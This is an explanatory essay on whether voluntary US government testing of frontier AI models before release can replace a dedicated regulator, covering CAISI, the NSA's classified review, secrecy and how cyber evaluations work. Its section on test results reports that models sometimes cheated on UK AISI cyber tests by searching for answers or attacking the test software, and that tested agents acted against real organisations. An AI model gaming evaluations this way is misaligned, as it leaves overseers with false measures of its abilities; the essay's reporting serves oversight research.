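# Can government testing of AI models before release replace a dedicated AI regulator?

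## What testing offers and what a regulator does

In government pre-release testing, a public body examines a new AI model before its developer releases it to customers. In the United States the practice dates from August 2024, when two developers signed the first agreements with a small institute in the Commerce Department. Developers grant access voluntarily and may refuse or withdraw it without breaking a law. Congress is now considering whether that is enough. In March 2026 the White House urged legislators not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" in its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence Legislative Recommendations*. On 17 November Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, argued that voluntary testing cannot substitute for national security oversight, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.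 By 4 December lawmakers had several bills in circulation but no clear consensus on which ideas to keep, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

The dispute concerns frontier AI models. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government and accepted by 28 countries and the European Union in November 2023, defines them as highly capable general-purpose models that could perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The definition changes as the technology advances, so a fixed list of tests soon goes out of date. Because the models are general-purpose, developers discover much of what they can do only after training them, unlike an engineer who designs a brake for a known purpose. The signatories acknowledged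 that such capabilities "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict".

Government testers set a model tasks in fields that worry security officials, such as cyberattack or the making of chemical weapons, and they attack the safeguards that should make it refuse. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of the British testing body, planned early evaluations in four areas: capabilities that help malicious users, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control, for instance through a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself. The paper says the state should do some of this work itself because tests that bear on national security require sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. It defines an evaluation as a systematic assessment of a system's safety-relevant properties. An evaluation produces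 information, but it is not a pass/fail test and sets no conditions for deployment.

A dedicated regulator would be a public body set up by statute to oversee AI, with powers to demand information, set rules and penalise breaches. It might also issue licences, which developers would need before releasing a model, or perhaps before operating at all. A regulator could do its other work without licensing, so arguments against licences don't necessarily count against having a regulator.

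Car safety shows the difference between testing and regulating. A laboratory can crash a car and publish the results, while an authority with recall powers can make the manufacturer fix every car with the defect. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does both. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), in a comparison with AI, describes how the agency crashes cars, shares the data with the public and prescribes national standards. The agency can also order recalls. A crash laboratory can buy its car from a dealer, but nobody can buy an AI model before its release, so a pre-release tester without legal powers has to work with whatever the developer chooses to hand over.

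### Where the testing institutes came from

Government testing grew out of a complaint about self-assessment. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said that only the companies developing new AI models were testing their safety, and that this "must change" (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). Britain hosted the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023.

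The day after the Declaration, a smaller group agreed to collaborate on testing the next generation of models before and after deployment. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as ten countries, the European Union and industry leaders, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. China, which had joined the Declaration, is not on the list. Developers remained responsible for devising and conducting safety tests, while governments recognised their "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken". The UK government presented this as a move away from leaving safety judgments solely to the companies. The move was modest, since the participants spoke of plans and a shared ambition, and no company took on a legal duty.

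The Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023 (Akin Gump, *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). It would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, and would develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). Britain launched its own institute a day later by making its Frontier AI Taskforce permanent. Ministers promised in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that developers would no longer be "marking their own homework".

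The British institute's founders wrote that it "is not a regulator", that it would not be responsible for release decisions, and that its work would depend on access to the companies' systems. Leading companies had already pledged this access to the Taskforce, and the government hoped they would extend it.

The American institute announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024. Each memorandum set a framework for access to major new models before and after public release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing risks (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, 2024). They were signed during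 a push for AI regulation that included a controversial bill in California (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety*, 2024). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the agreement and thought it important "that this happens at the national level" (SC Magazine, *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*). He could have meant only that Washington is the right place for testing or, more broadly, that states should stay out.

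Both institutes changed their names in 2025. On 14 February the British one became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* set out its new focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, which excluded bias and freedom of speech. But Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, insisted that the institute's work would not change. On 3 June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that officials had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. He kept the voluntary agreements and the evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, and gave the center the new task of representing American interests against "burdensome and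 unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

The purpose of the testing changed, though the testing itself went on much as before. In 2023 the British founders expected evaluations to inform a regulatory framework; two years later Lutnick was presenting the American center as a relief from regulation. He could do so by announcement because the center had no permanent legal standing. It still had none in May 2026, when three more developers joined the arrangement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By November it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In late September the president had ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they had written "Artificial Intelligence", as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new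 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes. The 2026 testing agreements date from the center's time as CAISI, which remains the more familiar name.

### Six tasks of oversight

Overseeing a dangerous product involves at least six tasks. One body may do them all, or several may share them. A country can do some of the tasks well while nobody does the rest.

1. Obtaining information. An overseer needs the model, the developer's own test results and its plans for deployment, including facts that the company would rather keep to itself. Expertise is no substitute for a power to demand them: New York's state testing programme, launched in November 2026, will draw on more than 80 scientists, yet it can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*.

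2. Measuring independently. Someone other than the developer has to check what the model can do, using methods and assessors that the developer did not pick. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) contains the complaint that AI safety claims rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors the companies select. "Entirely" goes too far, since CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026 on the Commerce Department's count, but private assessment does have this weakness.

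3. Deciding what is acceptable. A test may establish how much a model helps an attacker, and somebody must then judge whether that is too much. The judgment weighs risks to the public against benefits to users, and no measurement settles it.

4. Enforcing the decision. When a developer disagrees, an overseer needs some means of prevailing, such as an order, a fine or a ban on sale. A tester without these can still advise, and can embarrass a company by publishing, provided the terms of access and its own superiors allow it.

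5. Supervising after release. Users discover new uses, attackers find ways round safeguards, and developers update their models and connect them to new tools. An overseer therefore has to learn of incidents and be able to reopen an earlier judgment. The 2024 memoranda covered access after release, which helps, though access to a model is a different thing from a duty on the company to report what went wrong with it.

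6. Answering to the public and the courts. People should be able to read the rules and the reasons for a decision, legislators should be able to question whoever made it, and those it affects should be able to challenge it before a judge. In September 2026 the White House had still not published the voluntary testing framework it had completed the month before, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported.

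A statute doesn't guarantee any of this by itself. A regulator may have full power to demand documents but no staff who can understand them, in which case it will do the first task in name only and fail at the second. A voluntary arrangement may achieve a great deal while everyone cooperates. The useful test for either is to ask, for each task, who performs it and whether they could still do so if a developer objected.

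### Three claims that sound alike

In debates about government testing, people often conflate three claims: that testing is useful, that it is enough for now, and that it makes a regulator unnecessary.

Few people in the dispute deny that testing is useful. The Trump administration extended the testing agreements it inherited, and Gottheimer wants to make reviews compulsory. ABC News reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

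The claim that testing is enough for now depends on how dangerous today's models are, how willing developers are to cooperate, and how good the tests are. Someone can accept it and still want a regulator in three years, because any of these could change. Its defenders should explain what changes would make testing insufficient.

The claim that testing makes a regulator unnecessary is much broader. It has to hold for models far more capable than current ones, and for developers that are short of money or behind their rivals. Only this claim and the claim that testing is enough for now are about replacing a regulator, and evidence that testing is useful does not establish either. If testers find a serious flaw and the developer fixes it, testing has done some good, but this does not show what would have happened if the developer had refused.

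In the UK government paper that set up the institute, its founders wrote, "System evaluations alone are not sufficient to ensure safe and beneficial development." They regarded testing as a useful complement to regulation.

Someone can oppose a new AI regulator without believing that testing can replace it, because other things might. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance*, a defence of the White House position, supports relying on existing regulators with expertise in their own subjects. The agency that already supervises banks would deal with AI in banking, and other sectors would follow the same pattern. This is a stronger alternative to a dedicated regulator than testing alone, and it is the one that deserves an answer.

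### The two cases

The strongest case for replacing a dedicated regulator with pre-release testing, drawn from the positions of the White House, Lutnick and their allies, is as follows.

1. The gravest risks of frontier models come from a few capabilities, chiefly in cyberattack and in biological and chemical weapons.
2. Government testers can measure those capabilities before release.
3. Developers have reasons of their own to grant access and to act on what testers find.
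4. Existing agencies and courts can deal with the harms that testing misses.
5. A new regulator would slow American developers down and would write rules that the technology soon outruns.
6. So testing by agreement, together with existing law, can do the work of a dedicated regulator at lower cost.

The case against draws on Gottheimer, on advocates of compulsory audits and on critics who worry about CAISI's independence from the White House.

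1. A developer may refuse or withdraw voluntary access, and has most reason to do so when a test threatens to be expensive.
2. Tests can reveal a dangerous capability, but they cannot prove that a model lacks one.
3. Some harms arise inside the company before release or among users afterwards, where a pre-release test does not reach.
4. A finding protects nobody until someone acts on it, and under a voluntary arrangement the developer decides whether to act.
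5. Testers who depend on the goodwill of companies and of the government of the day may soften or withhold unwelcome results.
6. So a body with legal powers has to perform at least some of the six tasks.

The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. People who think testing can replace a regulator can admit that tests are imperfect and reply that a regulator would have to rely on the same ones, while their critics can admit that developers have cooperated so far. They disagree most sharply about whether developers would still want to cooperate if a finding put an important release at risk.

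The case against voluntary testing as a substitute also does not require a new regulator. It supports creating legal powers, which Congress could give to an agency that already exists. Gottheimer's own bill, introduced on 10 November 2026, would have the Commerce Department write the regulations and the National Security Agency review the models, according to MeriTalk.

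## How the US government obtains and tests unreleased models

The Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which Gottheimer's bill would put in charge, already take part in voluntary testing. Commerce runs CAISI, which has signed agreements with five developers. The NSA, the Pentagon's codebreaking and cyber agency, has the central role in a second, classified review, which President Trump ordered in June 2026 for models with strong hacking skills. Developers can take part in both programs, one or neither.

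### The agreements with CAISI

On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that CAISI had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements to reflect Lutnick's directives and the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the expansion a sharp change from an approach that had put rapid innovation first. Tom's Hardware described the five companies as every major frontier developer in the country, but they do not include Meta, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists among the companies in a separate White House accord on safety.

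If one of the five developers wanted to launch a new model, it would approach CAISI, industry's main contact in the federal government for testing commercial AI. CAISI would evaluate the model before launch and could evaluate it again afterwards.

Developers frequently give CAISI a version of the model with reduced safeguards, according to NIST. A finished model may refuse to explain how to break into a power station's controls, which doesn't show whether it could have answered. Testers can find that out by reducing the safeguards, and the answer matters because attackers sometimes get around them. Testers also need the finished model to check how well its safeguards work. "Frequently" implies that CAISI sometimes receives only a model with its safeguards in place, but NIST did not say how often.

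NIST did not describe how the access works either. A developer might install a copy of the model on government computers, or it might let testers send questions to a model on its own servers. Under the second method, the company's staff could in principle read the questions, which is a problem if they contain weapons knowledge that officials will not share. The agreements support testing in classified environments. CAISI also began working in March with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). If such methods prove practical, they could help protect both the developer's model and the government's questions.

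Evaluators from other parts of government may also take part in the testing. They regularly give feedback through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a CAISI-convened group of experts from several agencies. This gives CAISI access to specialists it would struggle to employ itself.

After testing a model, CAISI can share its findings with the developer and other officials. According to NIST, the purposes are to share information, support "voluntary product improvements" and give the government a clear understanding of what AI can do. The public has no right to see the findings. The Congressional Research Service pointed out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing. If CAISI finds something alarming, the developer may fix it, postpone the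 launch or release the model anyway.

Much about this exchange remains unknown. In its announcement, NIST named no models, gave no minimum testing period and mentioned no duty for developers to hand over training data, their own test results or release plans. Companies may well share some of this informally. Where they don't, CAISI has to infer from the model's behaviour what the developer already knows, such as whether an earlier version did something worse.

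CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on state-of-the-art models that the developers had not yet released. This is the best evidence for the voluntary system, because it shows that companies hand over valuable products before launch without a legal order. It is much weaker evidence that CAISI tests most models before release. The figure appears to include assessments after release, and several evaluations could concern the same model. NIST also did not say how many models the companies launched over the same period, so readers cannot calculate what share CAISI examined before launch.

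### The classified route

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and a voluntary framework through which developers could submit models. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft, contrasted the order with Trump's earlier AI orders, which largely dealt with deregulation and with the states. But the Congressional Research Service noted that some of its tasks resemble those in Joe Biden's 2023 AI order, which Trump rescinded on his first day back in office.

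The Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA) share the work. Commerce has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the signed order with a draft from May and reports that even this role was added late. The order does not mention CAISI, so the office that has completed more than 40 evaluations has no assigned role in the new process. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear which organisations should do technical work such as developing the benchmarks.

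A model whose cyber capabilities pass the government's threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", a term the order leaves officials to define. The order assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director, but lawyers and legislators have interpreted that phrase differently. It follows provisions on the benchmarks, the threshold and the sharing of assessments with developers and researchers.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* interprets this wording as the power to decide when a model has reached the threshold. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, interpreted it in his *CAISI Letter* (2026) as the power to decide when to share the assessments. The wording could also refer to setting the threshold itself. On any of these readings, an intelligence agency makes the decision, not a civilian body such as NIST, a point that the law firm Ropes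 & Gray stressed in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

The same developer could also use this route. It would first ask the government whether the model, which might still be under development, counts as covered. If it does, the developer could give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Officials would use this access to learn what the model can do. The developer and the government together choose the partners, which are organisations that get the model early, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Early access lets the partners find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have a similar tool.

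The government gets access to a model at most 30 days before the developer releases it to partners. If that release is planned for 1 March, access can begin no earlier than 30 January. A developer that hands the model over on 15 February gives officials two weeks and still complies with the order. The order sets no interval between the partners' access and the public launch, which might follow a day or several months later. It also does not require the developer to wait for the test results.

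The May draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, citing Politico, reports that industry representatives had argued the longer period would slow product releases. Delay hurts a developer when competitors launch new models every few weeks. But the length of a review should depend on how long the tests take, and the public part of the order contains no estimate of that.

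Because the benchmarks measure cyber capabilities, the order would not cover a model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. CAISI might cover such a model, since its work extends to biological and chemical weapons, but only if the developer has an agreement with CAISI and uses it. The Congressional Research Service listed three other ways models could escape the review: a major developer might decline to take part, officials might draw the criteria too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the danger.

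A developer that takes part may face questions it would rather not answer. The Congressional Research Service expects officials to ask about the model's architecture, its training data and the results of red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its faults. The order gives officials no power to compel answers. In return for access, it requires "appropriate" terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The order does not specify these terms, which would restrict what officials may do with the model and whom they may tell about it.

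Officials may not use this part of the order to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause covers development and publication as well as release, so it rules out a compulsory review under another name. It does not bind Congress, which could still pass a licensing law, and the administration has other means of pressure. Within two weeks of the order's signing, a federal ban stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The order contains no penalty for declining to participate, but the ban makes it less clear that participation is voluntary.

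The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government. If officials mishandled a model, the developer would have to rely on a contract or some other law. Members of the public could not sue under the order if they thought the NSA had neglected its task.

### A framework the public cannot read

Officials finished the framework close to the deadline. The White House announced its completion on 3 August but did not release the document or the testing metrics, or say when companies would begin using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework tests the hacking capabilities of advanced models. It came weeks after AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) had broken into companies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models'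 hacking powers*.

*The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported on 7 August that the process could influence how companies develop and use advanced AI, even though many details were confidential. CBS News reported that the White House still had not released the text by 10 September, and it apparently had not done so by 4 December either.

The missing text would show whether developers promise to submit every model that might qualify, or only to consider doing so. It might also specify what officials do when 30 days is not enough, whether CAISI carries out any of the tests, and who keeps the model after the review. Providing these details would not require disclosing any classified test questions.

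Developers who have joined the framework presumably know its terms, but their rivals, their customers and most legislators do not. This makes it hard to judge the claim that the framework is an adequate substitute for legislation. Unless the administration shared the text privately, Congress would have to assess that claim without knowing how demanding the agreement is.

### An office that one official can rearrange

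CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to the Associated Press. Neither CAISI nor the Commerce Department appears to publish how many people currently work at the center. The June order relies on existing appropriations and provides no new money. It creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, but the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically asked for funds for it.

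CAISI's $10 million budget limits how many models it can examine at once and how thoroughly it can test each one. That doesn't mean its work is poor. CAISI can borrow experts from other agencies, and the companies bear the main cost of building the models. But the budget is small for a system that might have to examine several new models in the same month, especially when developers want quick answers.

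The center's legal position is even weaker. Lawmakers had introduced draft legislation to give it permanent standing, but none had passed by 5 May, according to Tom's Hardware. No law therefore sets its mission, its leadership or its duty to report, and the administration has used that freedom repeatedly in 2026.

In April Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, became director of CAISI. Officials pushed him out four days later. The Washington Post reported that people in the White House were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. Burns had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic equity to take the job. Caution about such an appointment is defensible, since the director oversees tests of his former employer and its competitors, and giving up equity doesn't end his friendships there. Still, many of the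 people who know how to test frontier models learned to do so at frontier companies, and a ban on all of them would leave CAISI with few candidates. The concern also seems to have been about Anthropic in particular, rather than about ties to AI companies in general.

Chris Fall resigned as director of CAISI in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head while keeping his existing post (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The center still had no permanent director on 8 November.

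Meanwhile, control of the center seems to have been moving to the White House. In about April, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy there, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to co-manage the center, according to a senior Commerce official. The official spoke to The Information, whose report Reuters relayed on 12 October in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The administration was planning to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

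These accounts rest on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment. But the accounts are consistent with each other, and Budd's letter supports them slightly. The senator addressed his June complaint about this Commerce Department office to Cairncross and Kratsios and sent Lutnick a copy.

Critics fear that the executive branch will politicise decisions on cybersecurity and bioweapons, or that the center will soften its findings to please the technology industry. Others told the Associated Press that proximity to the president could bring the center prominence and perhaps money. An office close to the president may find it easier to get a reluctant company to talk, but harder to publish a finding that the president dislikes. A statute could require a Senate-confirmed director, a fixed term or regular reports to Congress,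 which could reduce political influence but not eliminate it. At present a cabinet secretary can change the center's arrangements at will.

### The Pentagon as customer and examiner

The dispute with Anthropic raises a different problem, because the government also buys the products it tests. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Trump both outlined a six-month phase-out of government use of Anthropic's tools. A federal judge called the designation "Orwellian". Two lawsuits were unresolved on 5 May, when CAISI announced that it had renegotiated its testing agreement with Anthropic.

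In April, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Anthropic's new model, Mythos Preview, while the Pentagon was trying to end its use of the company's products. The Daily Signal, which attributed this to Axios, added that Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 organisations because of its hacking capabilities. The June order gave the NSA director a leading role in deciding which models have dangerous hacking capabilities.

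Trump made the government's role as a buyer more explicit in a national security memorandum on 5 June, three days after the order. The memorandum directed defence and intelligence agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service. It also gave the NSA director a role in working with companies on the security of data centres and AI technology.

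An agency that both buys and tests models might treat a company harshly for refusing its terms, or treat a model leniently because its own staff want to use it. A developer negotiating a contract might hand over more than it thinks wise, or hold back a model until the negotiation ends. Secrecy makes all of these problems hard for outsiders to detect.

There is no public evidence that the dispute altered a test result. The renegotiated agreement suggests that Anthropic and CAISI were able to keep working together while the company fought the Pentagon in court. This counts in favour of the voluntary arrangement, which relies on mutual goodwill and might have collapsed at that point. However, the Post's account of Burns's removal suggests that the dispute influenced the choice of CAISI's director.

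Defenders of the NSA's role can argue that the agency understands offensive hacking better than almost anyone and that no civilian office could quickly match it. Senator Budd praised its expertise and wanted it to work alongside CAISI. The overlap between buying and testing comes partly from relying on that expertise. Legislation would not automatically end the overlap, since Gottheimer's bill would also leave the reviews to the NSA. Separating the two roles requires deciding where to put the testers, and Congress could get that wrong in a compulsory system as easily as the president could in a voluntary one.

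### The argument over secrecy

CAISI used to publish some of its work. It released evaluations of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025 and on 1 May 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that the White House was reining in the center as national security concerns grew. On 26 June, Budd wrote about reports that the center had been told to stop publishing its findings. By August, members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing reports. According to the Associated Press, the center was still not publishing its research in November.

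Both developers and the government have reasons to keep tests and their results secret. A developer that hands over an unreleased model exposes its most valuable trade secret, and would be less willing to do so if a competitor could read about the model's strengths and weaknesses before launch. A good test of whether a model can help build a weapon may contain some of the information needed to build it. A detailed report on which model is best at attacking a particular kind of network would interest a hostile intelligence service. Developers could also train future models to do well on any questions the government publishes.

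Secrecy carries its own risk because it gathers sensitive material in one place. The Congressional Research Service warned that model details and cyber-threat data concentrated in federal systems could become a target for malicious actors. The government therefore has reason to strictly secure whatever it keeps, and perhaps to keep less.

People who want more openness generally don't ask officials to publish weapons tests. Budd, who supported the administration's security aims, asked it to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI had used its DeepSeek reports to warn American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. Those reports show that some results can be published safely, but they are an easy case because DeepSeek's models were already public and no partner's trade secrets were at stake.

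Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that officials should publicly explain decisions that matter so much to the public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly argues for verifiable evidence over "institutional faith". Their argument applies especially to a finding that a model is safe enough. Outsiders can sometimes check a warning by reproducing the flaw after release, but if officials report no serious concern, or report nothing, they can't tell whether the evaluation was careful or hurried.

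Trade secrets and classified threats justify hiding test questions and a model's technical details. They give much less reason to hide the terms of the framework, how many models were tested before release, how long the testers had, or whether the developer made changes afterwards. Officials could publish this information without naming companies, but with only a handful of developers taking part, readers might still guess which one had problems. Under a voluntary arrangement, that company could then stop sending its models.

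## What the tests can and cannot establish

Government testers have to turn a broad worry, such as whether a model could help someone break into a company's network, into tasks with results they can count. Capability tests measure what a model can do with few or no safeguards, while safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get past a finished model's refusals. UK AISI publishes much more about its methods than CAISI does, so most of the public evidence on government testing is British.

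### How a capability test works

The simplest cyber tests are "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden text. UK AISI has a suite of 95 narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Capture-the-flag tasks are easy to score because the model either retrieves the text or doesn't. But each one tests a skill in isolation, and a real attacker has to combine dozens of steps across several machines.

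UK AISI therefore built simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack, from scouting a company's network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, testers gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview access to this network and directed it to attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

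The testers also had to decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means using instructions, tools and computing time to draw out everything a model can do. In July, agents that AISI was testing acted against real people and organisations. The institute's *Incident Report*, published afterwards, explains that it tests under "deliberately permissive conditions", with some safety filters off. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview could use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) in each run, and its results were still improving at that limit.

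A model doesn't make the same choices every time, so the testers ran the attack 10 times. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of them and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. By May, UK AISI had received a later checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview, which finished the attack in 6 of 10 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

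These scores mean little without a comparison, and testers often compare models with people. UK AISI gave its chemistry and biology questions to experts with doctorates or equivalent experience, who scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. Frontier models have since far surpassed the experts in biology. Because answering questions is very different from working in a laboratory, the institute also tests whether models can write experimental protocols and work out why an experiment went wrong. The cyber tests have less human data for comparison. UK AISI timed experts on just over a third of its narrow tasks and used estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more.

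Testers can also check a company's claims by comparing its model with earlier ones, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. DeepSeek presented it as roughly equal to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but in CAISI's private tests it performed closer to GPT-5, about eight months behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. CAISI also concluded that the gap between the United States and China was widening, while an index by the private firm Artificial Analysis shows it holding fairly steady. UK AISI, which looked only at cyber skills, put DeepSeek V4 Pro and another open model four to seven months behind. These results can all be accurate because each tester chose different tasks, but a legislator who saw only one would get a misleadingly firm answer.

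### Why a failure proves less than a success

A test can show that a model is able to take over a simulated network, but a failure doesn't show that it is unable to, because the testers might have given it too little computing time or poor tools. A failed test therefore sets only a lower bound on the model's abilities, which may be much greater.

UK AISI's results from this spring show how quickly a model's failure on a test can become outdated. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which involves the kind of technology that runs industrial equipment. UK AISI cautioned that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such technology, because it had got stuck in the range's ordinary IT section. A month later, the newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs.

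A model can also fail a task because its computing is limited. When UK AISI capped its narrow tasks at 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time. Without the cap, it solved the sixth every time as well. The institute keeps the cap so that it can compare models over several years, and acknowledges that the cap understates what they can do.

UK AISI spent five months building its hardest cyber range, "Zero Energy", a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December the institute announced that two had. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra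 solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. An official who had used Sol's failures to judge what AI could do would have badly underestimated the next generation.

Successes need checking as well, because models can cheat. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that all five models it examined sometimes broke the rules of its cyber tests, for instance by searching the internet for answers or attacking the software that ran the test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. The true rates may be higher, since the AI system that looked for cheating could have missed some. If testers count these runs as ordinary successes, they will overstate the skill they meant to measure.

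A model may also have seen a test's answers during training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company worried about this after GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a public test of its ability to exploit known software flaws. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra still did far better than Sol, so memorization is a poor explanation for its lead.

Even a real success proves a capability only under the conditions of the test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many caveats to the Zero Energy result. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and one important Windows protection was missing because it didn't work well in the simulation. A set-up mistake also let the models reach internal systems that the testers had meant to block at the start. The result shows that these models can work out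 new attacks on a well-configured network, but not that they could get past an alert security team.

### Ten runs, a hundred runs and a million uses

Luck can strongly affect results from a small number of runs. Suppose a model has the same chance of finishing The Last Ones on every run. After three successes in ten, the plausible range for that chance, given by the exact 95% interval, is about 7% to 65%. If the true chance were below 6.7%, three or more successes would occur less than 2.5% of the time. If it were above 65.2%, three or fewer would occur less than 2.5% of the time.

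The same calculation for six successes in ten gives an interval from about 26% to 88%. The two intervals overlap from 26% to 65%, so both versions of Mythos Preview could have the same chance of success. Two intervals can overlap a little even when there is a real difference, so a direct comparison is more informative. If both versions were equally good and nine of the twenty runs succeeded, a split at least as uneven as three and six would happen by chance about 37% of the time.

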